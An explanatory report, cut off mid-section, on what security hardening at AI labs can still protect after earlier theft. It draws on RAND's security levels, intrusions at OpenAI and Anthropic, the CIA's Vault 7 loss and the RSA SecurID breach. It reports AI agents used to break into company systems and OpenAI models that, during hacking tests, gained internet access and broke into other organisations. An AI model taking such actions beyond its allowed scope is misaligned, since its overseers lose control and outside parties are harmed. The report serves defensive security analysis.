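# Secrets stolen before security hardening, and what late hardening at AI labs can still protect

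## What later security upgrades can and cannot undo

Late hardening means strengthening an organisation's security, for example with stricter access rules, separate networks or closer monitoring of accounts, after somebody may already have copied valuable material from it. The timing matters a great deal for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI labs), because much of what they own consists of files and ideas that a thief can copy without removing anything. In August 2026, a month after outsiders had reached the private code of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one unnamed source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Such work can make further theft harder, but it has no effect on copies that already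 exist elsewhere.

Exfiltration, the copying of data out of an organisation without permission, leaves the original intact, so the owner may not notice the theft for years. Nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every copy, because others may remain on another disk, with a partner or in an archive. A court can forbid a known rival to use what it took, which may limit the damage, but the order works only against people the court can identify and compel. It is therefore prudent for the owner to assume that the copy is permanent.

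Hardening changes who can reach the lab's systems from the day it takes effect, so it can protect models the lab has not yet trained, methods its researchers have not yet found, and existing material the thief did not reach. It can also keep out a second thief. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. After a secret theft, securing the remaining copies can still be useful. One foreign intelligence service may hold the stolen file, but every other rival still lacks it unless that service passes it on.

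A security team can do much more about an intruder who is still inside, because it can close the accounts and machines the intruder uses and repair the point of entry. The July 2026 intrusion at OpenAI shows the difference. Researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to exploit a flaw in Discourse, which hosts OpenAI's public discussion forum. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that this gave them authentication tokens, the strings of characters that let a user into an online service, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees. The tokens gave the researchers access to ChatGPT, through which they could read files in a private code repository. The whole sequence took less than 72 hours, according to Hacktron's account in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*.

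Discourse fixed the flaw, and OpenAI revoked the affected tokens and sessions and narrowed what such tokens could do. These changes ended the access but could not undo what had already been read. Hacktron's researchers said they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data, and OpenAI's review found only limited reads of the repository. If the researchers had been hostile, OpenAI would still have had to work out which files they had copied after it made the same repairs. Any estimate of what late hardening still protects should therefore start from the assumption that the intruder has lost access but kept the stolen material.

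### What an AI lab holds

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves. RAND singles them out because they combine all the computing power, data and methods that went into training. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the structure fixed before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and the much smaller amount of computing power required to run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how a thief could then strip out the model's safeguards, hand the model to others and wipe out years of the developer's lead.

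Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a lab train or run better models with the same computing power. They are much smaller than weights and harder to lock away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, cites workshop participants who said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the central component of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A stolen method is useless without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has them can use the method to improve several generations of models, whereas stolen weights yield only one model.

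Source code contains many such methods, along with the ordinary software that runs the company. At OpenAI, anybody with access to the code could see the technical details of many company projects, according to former employees and others who spoke to NDTV. Labs also hold the passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys that open their systems. These are replaceable secrets, meaning that they become useless to a thief once the owner replaces them and cancels the old ones, which is called rotation. The exposure window is the time between the theft of a secret and the moment it stops working. A theft can cause harm during this window even when the victim is a security company, as RSA's customers learned in 2011 when thieves took the secret values behind the company's SecurID login tokens.

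Internal discussions include messages, meeting notes and forum posts. A hacker followed staff conversations of this kind at OpenAI in 2023, according to Tweakers' *'OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen'*, a Dutch summary of New York Times reporting. Personal data on staff includes home addresses, family details and travel plans. A thief may want this data mainly to get something else, such as model weights. RAND lists bribery, extortion and deceiving employees among the ways to reach the weights.

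For each kind of stolen material, it matters whether the lab can replace it, whether it loses value over time, and whether it helps someone break in again.

| What the lab holds | Can the lab replace it? | Does it lose value with time? | Does it help someone break in again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No. The lab can train a better model, but the stolen one keeps working | Yes, as newer models overtake it, though its abilities do not shrink | Indirectly, if the model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws |
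| Algorithmic secrets | No | Yes, over anything from weeks to years | Rarely |
| Source code | In part. The lab can repair flaws that the code reveals, but cannot hide its design again | Yes, as the lab rewrites it | Yes, through flaws and any passwords left in it |
| Credentials and keys | Yes, by rotation | They keep their full value until rotation, then have none | Yes, until rotation |
| Internal discussions | No | Plans age quickly, descriptions of systems and people more slowly | Sometimes, by showing whom to target and how systems fit together |
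| Personal data on staff | Mostly no. A phone number can change, a birth date cannot | Slowly | Yes, through impersonation, pressure or recruitment |

The rows overlap, so one theft can belong to several of them. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that Monorepo, the repository Hacktron reached, is a large store of the company's algorithmic secrets, though they did not think it contained weights. In UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one lacks the weights and other critical information about its models. The two accounts differ on how much of OpenAI's methods a reader could learn from the shared code. Outsiders cannot settle this, and OpenAI can do so only by going through the files. Stolen weights can also belong to more than one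 row, because they can reveal some of the techniques that produced them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

Most answers in the table's second column depend on what other people know. A thief's head start is the time saved compared with developing the same thing or learning it by other means, including diffusion, the spread of methods by lawful or tolerated routes such as papers, open models and hiring. Suppose a thief copies a training method in March and another lab publishes it in September. The head start is at most six months, and shorter if putting the method to work takes longer than reading about it. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of another developer, in months or in equivalent computing power. A theft may shorten that lead by much less than the head start if the thief has too few chips to use the method fully.

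### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of hardening at AI labs usually refer to a RAND scale that ranks systems from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5) by the strongest class of attacker they can probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs, roughly one person with limited skills, a few days and up to $1,000. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates, with about ten experienced people, several months and $1 million, as well as insiders, who may have far less money but already have access. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and the backing of a state. The most capable countries can run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations to which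 those countries give top priority, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. At SL3, staff may use model weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and at SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to achieve it.

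A security level describes resistance to attack at a given time. If a file is stolen from a lab at SL2 this year, reaching SL4 next year won't protect that file. A level also applies to a particular kind of asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a separate set of five levels for algorithmic secrets, against the same five classes of attacker, because the measures that protect a few large files do little for knowledge spread across laptops, documents and people's memories. A lab could reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

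OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which relays a Financial Times report based on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the claim, and neither company had commented. If the report is right, neither lab could yet count on stopping a routine operation by a leading state agency, and their earlier security was probably no better. This makes past theft plausible but does not establish that any took place.

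### The public record on weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, states that as of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing model weights from an AI company. It does mention other security breaches in the industry, and it found that the strength of security differs between developers. RAND had earlier remarked that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. It was referring to a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in early 2024. The two accounts are compatible because a leak can begin with someone who received the file legitimately, though the result for the developer is much the same as after a theft.

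Press accounts from 2026, through early December, describe further incidents but no confirmed theft of weights. Hacktron's researchers read code. In October the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, a case that involves conversations rather than weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that China-based companies were extracting capabilities from American models by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of somebody else's. Better security for the weights would not prevent this, because distillation can extract capability through the same service that paying customers use, while the weights stay in the lab.

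The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A lab that discovers a theft also has reasons to keep quiet about it. An individual lab can learn more from its own access logs than from the public record, if the logs go back far enough.

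### The order of the estimate

Estimating what late hardening can still protect takes seven steps. The early steps rule out some material, so the harder judgements about rivals apply only to what is left.

1. Establish what left the lab, when it left, and how certain that is.
2. Rotate every credential and key that the thief could have reached, and note how long each exposure window lasted.
3. Pick out the remaining material that would help somebody break in again, such as code with unrepaired flaws or personal data on staff.
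4. Estimate how long the stolen technical knowledge stays valuable, given the pace of diffusion.
5. Judge what a particular rival could do with it, given that rival's computing power, data and engineers.
6. Calculate what late hardening still protects, by comparing the lead that remains after the theft with the lead the lab would have if it left its security as it is.
7. Decide what to harden first.

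## Establishing what was taken

A lab that suspects an earlier theft has to reconstruct it from whatever records it kept at the time. OpenAI's 2023 breach is the best-known case at an AI company. More than three years later, the public does not know who the intruder was or how much they copied.

### The OpenAI forum breach

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work (not the public help forum that Hacktron entered in 2026). The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a Malaysian reprint of the New York Times article that made the breach public in July 2024, attributes this account to two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its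 models.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a company meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought a private individual was responsible, someone with "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. The company did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

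Some employees were less confident. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later published a longer argument for tighter security at AI labs. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He called the firing politically motivated, but the company said his security concerns played no part in it.

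In November 2026 Reuters added, in the article that NDTV carried, that the hacker took information about GPT-4 and that OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels on the messaging service Slack that were open to the whole company. Those channels may still have held a good deal of technical material. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub, and that some employees worried about how many colleagues could see it. OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

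Neither article identifies the hacker, says how long the access lasted or estimates how many messages the hacker copied. The executives may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but an individual can still sell or give a copy of the material to a government or a competitor. How much the phrase "no known ties" means also depends on how hard somebody looked for them.

A company that investigates alone sees mainly its own side of an intrusion. Police can get a court order for internet providers' account records, and an intelligence agency may recognise an attacker's machines from other cases. OpenAI kept the breach from the FBI and so gave up its best chance to check whether the hacker was really acting alone. That chance is probably gone now, since providers do not keep such records for ever. Neither article mentions a private outside investigation, so the assessment seems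 to have rested on OpenAI's own judgement.

OpenAI disclosed more about a later incident. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, several of its models gained internet access and broke into the systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what had happened, and published a full technical report. The public knows about the 2023 breach only from anonymous sources and short company statements.

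### How investigators measure a loss

Investigators start with the account or key the intruder used and the dates the intruder gained and lost it. They then need to find out what that account or key gave access to, what the intruder opened, and what data left the network.

An account's permissions determine what it can reach. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, quotes Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania, on how to check an AI coding agent, a program that reads and changes code on an engineer's behalf. His questions also apply to any stolen account: which repositories it can read, which it can change, and whether it can get at stored passwords or connected systems. GitHub grants read permission for a whole repository, so an account that can read one project in a shared repository, such as OpenAI's Monorepo, can read the others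 too. A company can require a second engineer to approve each change, but that rule limits only what an intruder can alter.

Investigators need to know what permissions the account used in the theft had that day. A lab that has hardened its systems since then will underestimate the loss if it relies on what the account can reach today.

Access logs record which account opened which file, and when. They are the best evidence of what an intruder read, but they often cover only some systems, and many companies delete them after a few months. If the intruder used a stolen employee account, the entries appear under that employee's name. Investigators then have to separate the intruder's entries from the employee's by time of day, device or network address, which is difficult if the intruder carefully imitated the employee.

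Records of outbound traffic show how much data left and where it went. They are most useful for model weights, because stealing them means moving very large files. Methods are far smaller. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the algorithmic knowledge foreign spies want sometimes amounts to a few lines of code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies*. If outbound traffic looked normal throughout the period in question, a lab has some reason to think that its weights stayed inside, but almost no evidence about whether its methods did.

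Even good outbound records have gaps. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, researchers at the security company Varonis found that certain anonymous requests from a customer's private network on Amazon's cloud service to outside storage produced no log entry. An intruder could have used them to copy data out unseen. Amazon has since closed the gap, but any earlier copying by this route remains unlogged.

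Access logs don't capture thefts that never touch the network, such as recording a conversation, which an OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 allegedly set out to do. According to a court filing reported by NDTV, he also used an internal AI tool to look up documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Searches like these can leave a record that investigators can check later. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

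This evidence gives the lab a lower and an upper limit on what was taken. The intruder took at least the files the logs show them copying, and at most everything the account could reach. Better records narrow the gap between the two limits. Without records, the lab should plan for the upper limit.

### The CIA's unmeasured loss

In the CIA's case, the limits were far apart. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had obtained a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), written by an internal team that October, describes the theft as the largest data loss in the agency's history. A redacted part of the report became public when the Justice Department included it in court filings, according to a letter from the US senator Ron Wyden about the intelligence agencies' security.

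The task force concluded that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in the spring of 2016, equivalent to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text. It could not narrow this range because DevLAN, the development network that held the tools, had no monitoring of individual users' activity and no robust audit of its servers. Other weaknesses gave the employee wider access or made copying easier. Users shared administrators' passwords, the network had no effective controls on removable storage, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. DevLAN nevertheless met all the agency's requirements for such systems at the time.

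The task force could still infer some of what was taken from what WikiLeaks published. The documents came from two parts of DevLAN, a code repository and a platform for shared notes, and the task force judged that WikiLeaks had everything in both. It was moderately confident that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools. WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though the Gold folder held newer ones that were easier to use. The folder was also better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy out. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of what it held.

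This reasoning is careful, but most of it was possible only because the recipient of the stolen files published some of them. If a foreign intelligence service had received them, the investigators would have had nothing to compare. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks' announcement, a year after it happened. The task force wrote that if the employee had stolen the data for a hostile state, the agency might still not know. It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on comparable CIA systems.

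An AI lab's shared code and chat channels are more like DevLAN than a vault. Engineers use them all day, need quick access to one another's work and have little patience with controls that slow them down. The unit that ran DevLAN prioritized building tools over securing its systems, and former OpenAI staff have complained of similar priorities at their company. A lab can set up monitoring now, but to work out what was taken in any earlier theft, it will have to rely on the logs it kept at the time.

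### What intruders could reach and what they read

In 2026 outside researchers broke into both OpenAI and Anthropic and then reported themselves. An assessor can rarely compare an intruder's account with the victim's, and even in these cases the accounts do not match exactly.

Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), written by the researchers who entered OpenAI in July, says the employee accounts they took over gave them huge reach in theory, because employees can connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to GitHub, Slack and email. The researchers say they used very little of this access. To prove they had it without reading internal code, they told one employee's Codex to propose a single change in the main repository. According to Mint, the limited reads that OpenAI's review found were of code changes and metadata (information about the repository rather than its files).

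Both accounts could be true. Codex may have opened some material while preparing the proposal, and the researchers may never have looked at it. Only somebody with OpenAI's logs can check this. The proposal was easy to find because a repository keeps a visible history of suggested changes. Reading code leaves no such history, so an intruder who only wanted to copy it would have been harder to trace.

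OpenAI also had to consider other intruders. Hacktron stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC on 25 July, and OpenAI confirmed its repair at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Until then, Hacktron writes, anyone who logged in to the public forum could have lost control of their account in the same way. Someone else could have found the flaw before Hacktron and not reported it, so the review needs to cover the whole period from the day the flaw appeared until the repair.

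In October Cathedral Systems, a security start-up whose founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Its researchers had failed for several days before its AI agents got in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents accessed meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post report, writes that they found routes to this material, including Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. The difference matters because an agent can find a route to a Slack channel without opening any of its messages.

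Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic says Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but no source code, model weights or conversations with customers. Anthropic's reported statements do not address how many Slack messages the agents opened. These messages may be the most valuable part of the loss, since they are the same kind of material that the hacker took from OpenAI in 2023.

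Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. If that is true, Cathedral's report is not a complete list of what its agents read, and Anthropic has to rely on its own logs. Anthropic says its monitoring detected "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anybody else had used the flaws. The more likely Anthropic was to notice such use, the more reassuring this is.

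### Theft that nobody noticed

A simple calculation makes this dependence exact. Let p be the probability that a theft took place, estimated before considering whether the lab detected one. Let d be the probability that the lab would have detected a theft by now if one had happened. Assume that the lab never mistakes harmless activity for a theft.

The lab can have found nothing for two reasons. Either somebody stole the material and the lab missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or there was no theft, which has probability 1−p. Together these add up to 1−pd. The probability of theft, given that the lab has detected nothing, is therefore

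p(1−d) / (1−pd).

Suppose the probability that a lab has been robbed, p, is 0.5, and the probability that a robbed lab has noticed, d, is 0.2. Out of 100 such labs, thieves have robbed 50, and 10 of those have noticed. Of the 90 labs that have found nothing, 40 (44%) have lost something. If d is 0.8, 40 of the 50 victims have noticed, and 10 of the 60 labs that have found nothing (17%) are victims. These inputs, and those in the table below, are illustrative. Nobody has measured either probability for a real lab.

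| Probability of theft before considering detection (p) | After no detection, weak monitoring (d = 0.2) | After no detection, strong monitoring (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

If a lab's monitoring is weak, finding no sign of theft is only weak evidence that none occurred. Finding nothing multiplies the odds of theft by 1−d, where d is the chance that monitoring would have detected a theft, so a d of 0.2 reduces the odds by only a fifth. If d is zero, as it nearly was for a silent theft from DevLAN, the lack of an alarm is not evidence either way. Teams that search for sunken ships use the same rule. A fruitless search lowers the chance that the wreck is in the searched area much less in deep water than in shallow water, because searchers are more likely to miss a wreck in deep water.

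The value of d depends on what the thief took. A lab that watches for large outbound transfers might have a d of 0.8 for its weights and 0.2 for a page of notes on a training method. If p were 0.5 for both, the table would give a 17% chance that the weights had been stolen and a 44% chance that the notes had. The lab should therefore calculate separately for each kind of material. It should also recalculate as time passes, because d rises as undetected intrusions have longer to come to light. One that nobody has noticed after a month may still be discovered in the third year.

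The intrusions of 2026 offer some indirect evidence about d. Hacktron later tested the same type of flaw in image-processing software at several other companies. Its researchers say they sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the targets' systems, and that they know of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. This suggests that the chance of detecting a break-in at the point of entry is low. However, Hacktron sells security services and has an interest in alarming results, and some companies may have noticed without telling it. A company that misses the break-in may still catch the copying. Anthropic noticed part of Cathedral's activity, and Cathedral's agents had been at work for a much shorter time than a state agency usually takes.

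A lab can get a better figure for its detection rate, d, by staging intrusions and counting how many its monitoring catches. OpenAI announced on 3 November 2026 that Cathedral's researchers would use its models to challenge its defences, in a post that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). Testers usually have little time and no great need to hide, so the share caught probably overstates how well the lab would do against a patient thief. Such a test also measures today's monitoring, so for a theft in 2023 the lab needs its 2023 rate, which it can estimate from the logs and alarms in use then.

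Finding one thief should probably raise the estimated probability that others stole secrets too, since anyone else who knew of the weakness that let the thief in could have used it.

### How likely theft was in the first place

When monitoring is weak, the answer depends mostly on p, which is hard to estimate. One very high figure comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI without dealing with its risks. In a podcast interview some weeks later, he said China already had spies in both companies and, when the host pressed him, said he was 90% certain.

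Coxon's view deserves consideration because he has worked at both labs, but the reasons he gave are weak. He said that people at the labs talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026). He accused no particular employee and acknowledged that he was not a specialist in security procedures. He also argued that the labs vet their staff far less than defence contractors do, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

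Coxon's claim should raise p only to the extent that he would be more likely to make it if there were spies than if there were none. Staff in his position would probably joke about spies either way, and a researcher in pre-training would not normally see the results of an internal investigation. Suppose someone like him would make the claim in 60% of cases with spies and 50% of cases without. A lab that had put p at 50% would then raise it to about 55%. Weak vetting is a better reason for concern because it makes placing a spy easier, but a lab already knows its own hiring practices.

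His figure also concerns the presence of spies, whereas p concerns theft. A spy might work in sales or still be waiting for instructions. If the chance of a spy were 90%, and the chance that the spy had reached valuable technical material were 50%, the chance of theft by this route would be 45%. Hacking from outside would add to the overall chance of theft.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called Coxon's statement irresponsible, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. In the reported remark, Triolo gives no estimate of his own and no reason to think the labs are free of spies. But his criticism is fair, because Coxon made a very serious claim on very little evidence. Such a claim would mostly harm people who have done nothing wrong. In a count by the think tank MacroPolo, researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI specialists working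 in the United States, slightly more than Americans did. Coxon said he did not want a witch hunt, though he thought a ban on Chinese citizens at the labs would probably come.

Amodei had made a milder claim 18 months earlier. Techzine reports that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from AI companies. This too was an assumption rather than a finding. A chief executive may hear things from the government that a researcher does not, but Amodei was also asking the government for help with security at the time.

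Court cases are stronger evidence. NDTV reports that in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. The conviction establishes that at least one insider at a leading AI developer succeeded, but not that anyone did the same at OpenAI or Anthropic. The low cost of some attacks also suggests that p should be higher for a lab that several governments want to steal from. Hacktron says its whole campaign against large companies took three researchers two months and less than $3,000 in AI model fees. That is well below the $10,000 that RAND allows an opportunistic professional at SL2, although Hacktron's researchers were unusually skilled.

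None of this justifies 90% for a particular lab, or a figure close to zero. For unpublished methods, which many employees can read and which fit in a short message, 50% seems a reasonable starting point. The figure should be lower for weights, because fewer people can reach them and a thief has to move far more data. A lab should then repeat its calculation with p at 10% and at 90%. If it would harden the same systems in both cases, it can start work without settling the argument about spies.

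## Replacing stolen keys and credentials

Replacing keys and credentials is a sensible first step because it is worthwhile even if nobody copied the old ones. If someone did, replacement makes the stolen copies useless, which few other repairs can do. The case of RSA, a US security company, shows how much depends on speed and clear instructions. In March 2011, RSA announced the theft of information about SecurID, the login tokens that governments, banks and defence contractors used to control remote access. New tokens would have made the stolen information useless, but RSA did not offer them to its corporate customers in general until 81 days after the announcement.

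### How a SecurID code works

A SecurID token is usually a key fob with a small screen, which shows a code that changes every 30 or 60 seconds. Each token contains its own seed, a random secret number that the factory puts there, and a clock. Lecture slides from Boston University, *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, write the calculation as

code = H(seed, time, serial number)

where H is a function that turns its inputs into a short number without giving any practical clue to the seed. The customer's login server has a copy of each seed and its own clock, so it can do the same calculation and compare the result with what the user typed.

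To log in, an employee normally enters a user name, a personal identification number (PIN) and the current code, so stealing only the PIN or only the token is not enough. A stolen seed undermines this protection because the thief can calculate the code for any minute without the token. The function that calculates the codes was not a major obstacle, since software that imitated an older version of the tokens had circulated since 2000.

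A thief with a large collection of seeds would still need an employee's user name and PIN, and would have to know which seed belonged to that employee. A program that secretly records keystrokes on the employee's computer could supply all of this. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the thief had the seeds of 40 million tokens, the number that press reports gave for SecurID hardware in 2011, about 40 of them would by chance produce the recorded code at the time of the login. A second recorded login would almost certainly identify the right seed, because the chance that any of the 40 wrong ones also matched would be about 1 in 25,000.

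### The theft and the March letter

According to *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details* (Rashid, 2011), the intruders began by emailing four RSA employees. The mail system moved the messages to the junk folder, but one employee opened the attached spreadsheet. Code in the spreadsheet used a then-unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to give the intruders control of the computer.

On 17 March 2011 RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, published an open letter to customers, which RSA's parent company, EMC (2011), included in a filing to the US financial regulator. The letter said that the attackers had extracted information related to SecurID. Coviello was confident that the information did not let them successfully attack any customer directly, but he warned that it could weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. The letter also said that RSA had further hardened its own systems. The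 hardening could protect seeds that RSA had not yet made, but not those in tokens that customers already carried.

A note to customers titled "Required Actions for SecurID Installations" gave nine overall recommendations, including stricter PIN rules, closer monitoring of access rights, better protection for servers running security software and a check on whether help desks gave away useful information. None of the nine told customers to replace their tokens. Several make most sense if the seeds had been stolen, since the user name and PIN would then be the main remaining barrier. But the note did not explain this, and a busy administrator could easily have taken it for standard advice.

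A second note from RSA said that the attackers needed additional information that only customers held. This suggests that the attackers lacked only that information, which would hardly be true unless they had at least some seeds. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, concluded from this that the attackers had taken everything RSA had on SecurID, which is more than the note's wording supports. When its executive discussed the attack publicly in June, RSA still declined to say what it had lost.

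### Lockheed Martin and the June offer

In May intruders broke into the network of Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, reportedly through the system that let employees log in remotely with SecurID tokens. According to Dark Reading, Lockheed turned off remote access on the day it detected the attack and told people who worked from home to come into company offices for at least a week. On 25 May it told remote workers that they would get new tokens and ordered all 133,000 employees to reset their network passwords. Changing both made sense because a thief who had recorded an employee's keystrokes could have had the password as well as the token's codes. Lockheed said the attack had compromised no customer, program or employee personal data.

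RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information stolen from it. Four days later, Coviello offered new tokens to companies that used SecurID to protect their networks and intellectual property, and extra monitoring to those that used it to protect consumers' financial transactions. In EMC's *Q2 FY2011 Earnings Call Transcript* (2011), chief financial officer David Goulden said that the first group made up the vast majority of customers but had about a third of the tokens in use. That would be about 13 million tokens if 40 million were in use. The other two thirds belonged to a small number of customers, most of which had very large numbers of consumers to protect.

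RSA's letter did not give the date of the theft, so the exposure windows below start on 17 March, the date of the letter, and are shorter than the true windows.

| SecurID customer | Response | Exposure window, counted from 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Replaced all its tokens | Ended when the new tokens were in use, on a date it did not publish |
| Lockheed Martin | Promised new tokens to remote workers on 25 May | At least 69 days |
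| Company that waited for the general offer and accepted it | Received new tokens some time after 6 June | At least 81 days |
| Company that kept its old tokens | Relied on PINs and RSA's other advice | Until the old tokens expired |
| Company with consumer users that chose monitoring | Watched transactions for signs of fraud | Until the old tokens expired |

The 81 days also don't include the time customers needed to receive the new tokens, hand them out and cancel the old ones. This could take weeks for a company with offices in several countries. The intruders reached Lockheed's network by 25 May, so they had used the stolen information at least 12 days before the general offer.

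Many customers never accepted the offer. About 10% of SecurID customers worldwide replaced their tokens, according to iTnews' *RSA token replacement highest downunder after breach*. RSA had more than 30,000 customers, so this would be about 3,000. The number of tokens replaced is hard to estimate from these figures, because one large company may have had more tokens than hundreds of small ones.

EMC recorded a charge of $66 million for the second quarter of 2011, about 1.4% of its $4.85 billion revenue for that quarter. *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* (Schwartz, 2011) describes this as money EMC spent between April and June, but Goulden presented it as a provision for the tokens and monitoring that customers might ask for. The charge excluded the first quarter's costs for investigating the attack, hardening RSA's systems and helping customers. Customers paid for the rest of the response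 themselves, so EMC's figure does not include Lockheed's disrupted week and 133,000 password resets.

### How firm the link to Lockheed is

At first, the connection rested on inference and unnamed sources. On 28 May Verizon's security bloggers dismissed the story as a "nascent hypothesis", according to a reader's comment on a post by Schneier (2011). EMC said the next day that it was too early to speculate. Both positions were reasonable at the time because Lockheed had not publicly said how the intruders got in.

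RSA's confirmation on 2 June largely settled whether information stolen from it in March was used against Lockheed. Threatpost (2011) quotes Coviello's letter of 6 June, in which he wrote that the information "had been used as an element of an attempted broader attack" on Lockheed. RSA had a strong reason to deny this, since the admission was likely to cost it money and customers. Goulden repeated the admission to investors in July.

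General Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command and director of the NSA, gave further evidence the following year. In *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), he told senators that the RSA theft had let attackers with counterfeit credentials victimise at least one US defence contractor, which he did not name. He also said that intruders had breached the systems of some users outside the Defense Department soon after the theft, so there may have been more than one victim. Lockheed's earlier statement that its intruders got no customer or program data is compatible with Alexander's account, because intruders can enter a network without taking anything important.

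His remarks are less useful on the technical details. According to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012), he said that the attackers took "certifications" and underlying software, and his written statement also refers to stolen certificates. SecurID codes, however, depend on seeds. He probably meant to give senators a general idea of the theft. He raised RSA in answer to a question about Chinese espionage, which suggests that he blamed China, but he gave no evidence for this in the open session.

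The use of RSA's information against Lockheed is therefore well established, but nobody has publicly shown how the intruders used it, and the companies did not confirm that it consisted of seeds. The evidence for other victims is weaker. Carr mentions an internal email at L-3 Communications, another defence contractor, that reportedly described an attack with duplicate SecurID tokens. But Coviello wrote in June that Lockheed was the only confirmed case.

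### How the vague letter delayed rotation

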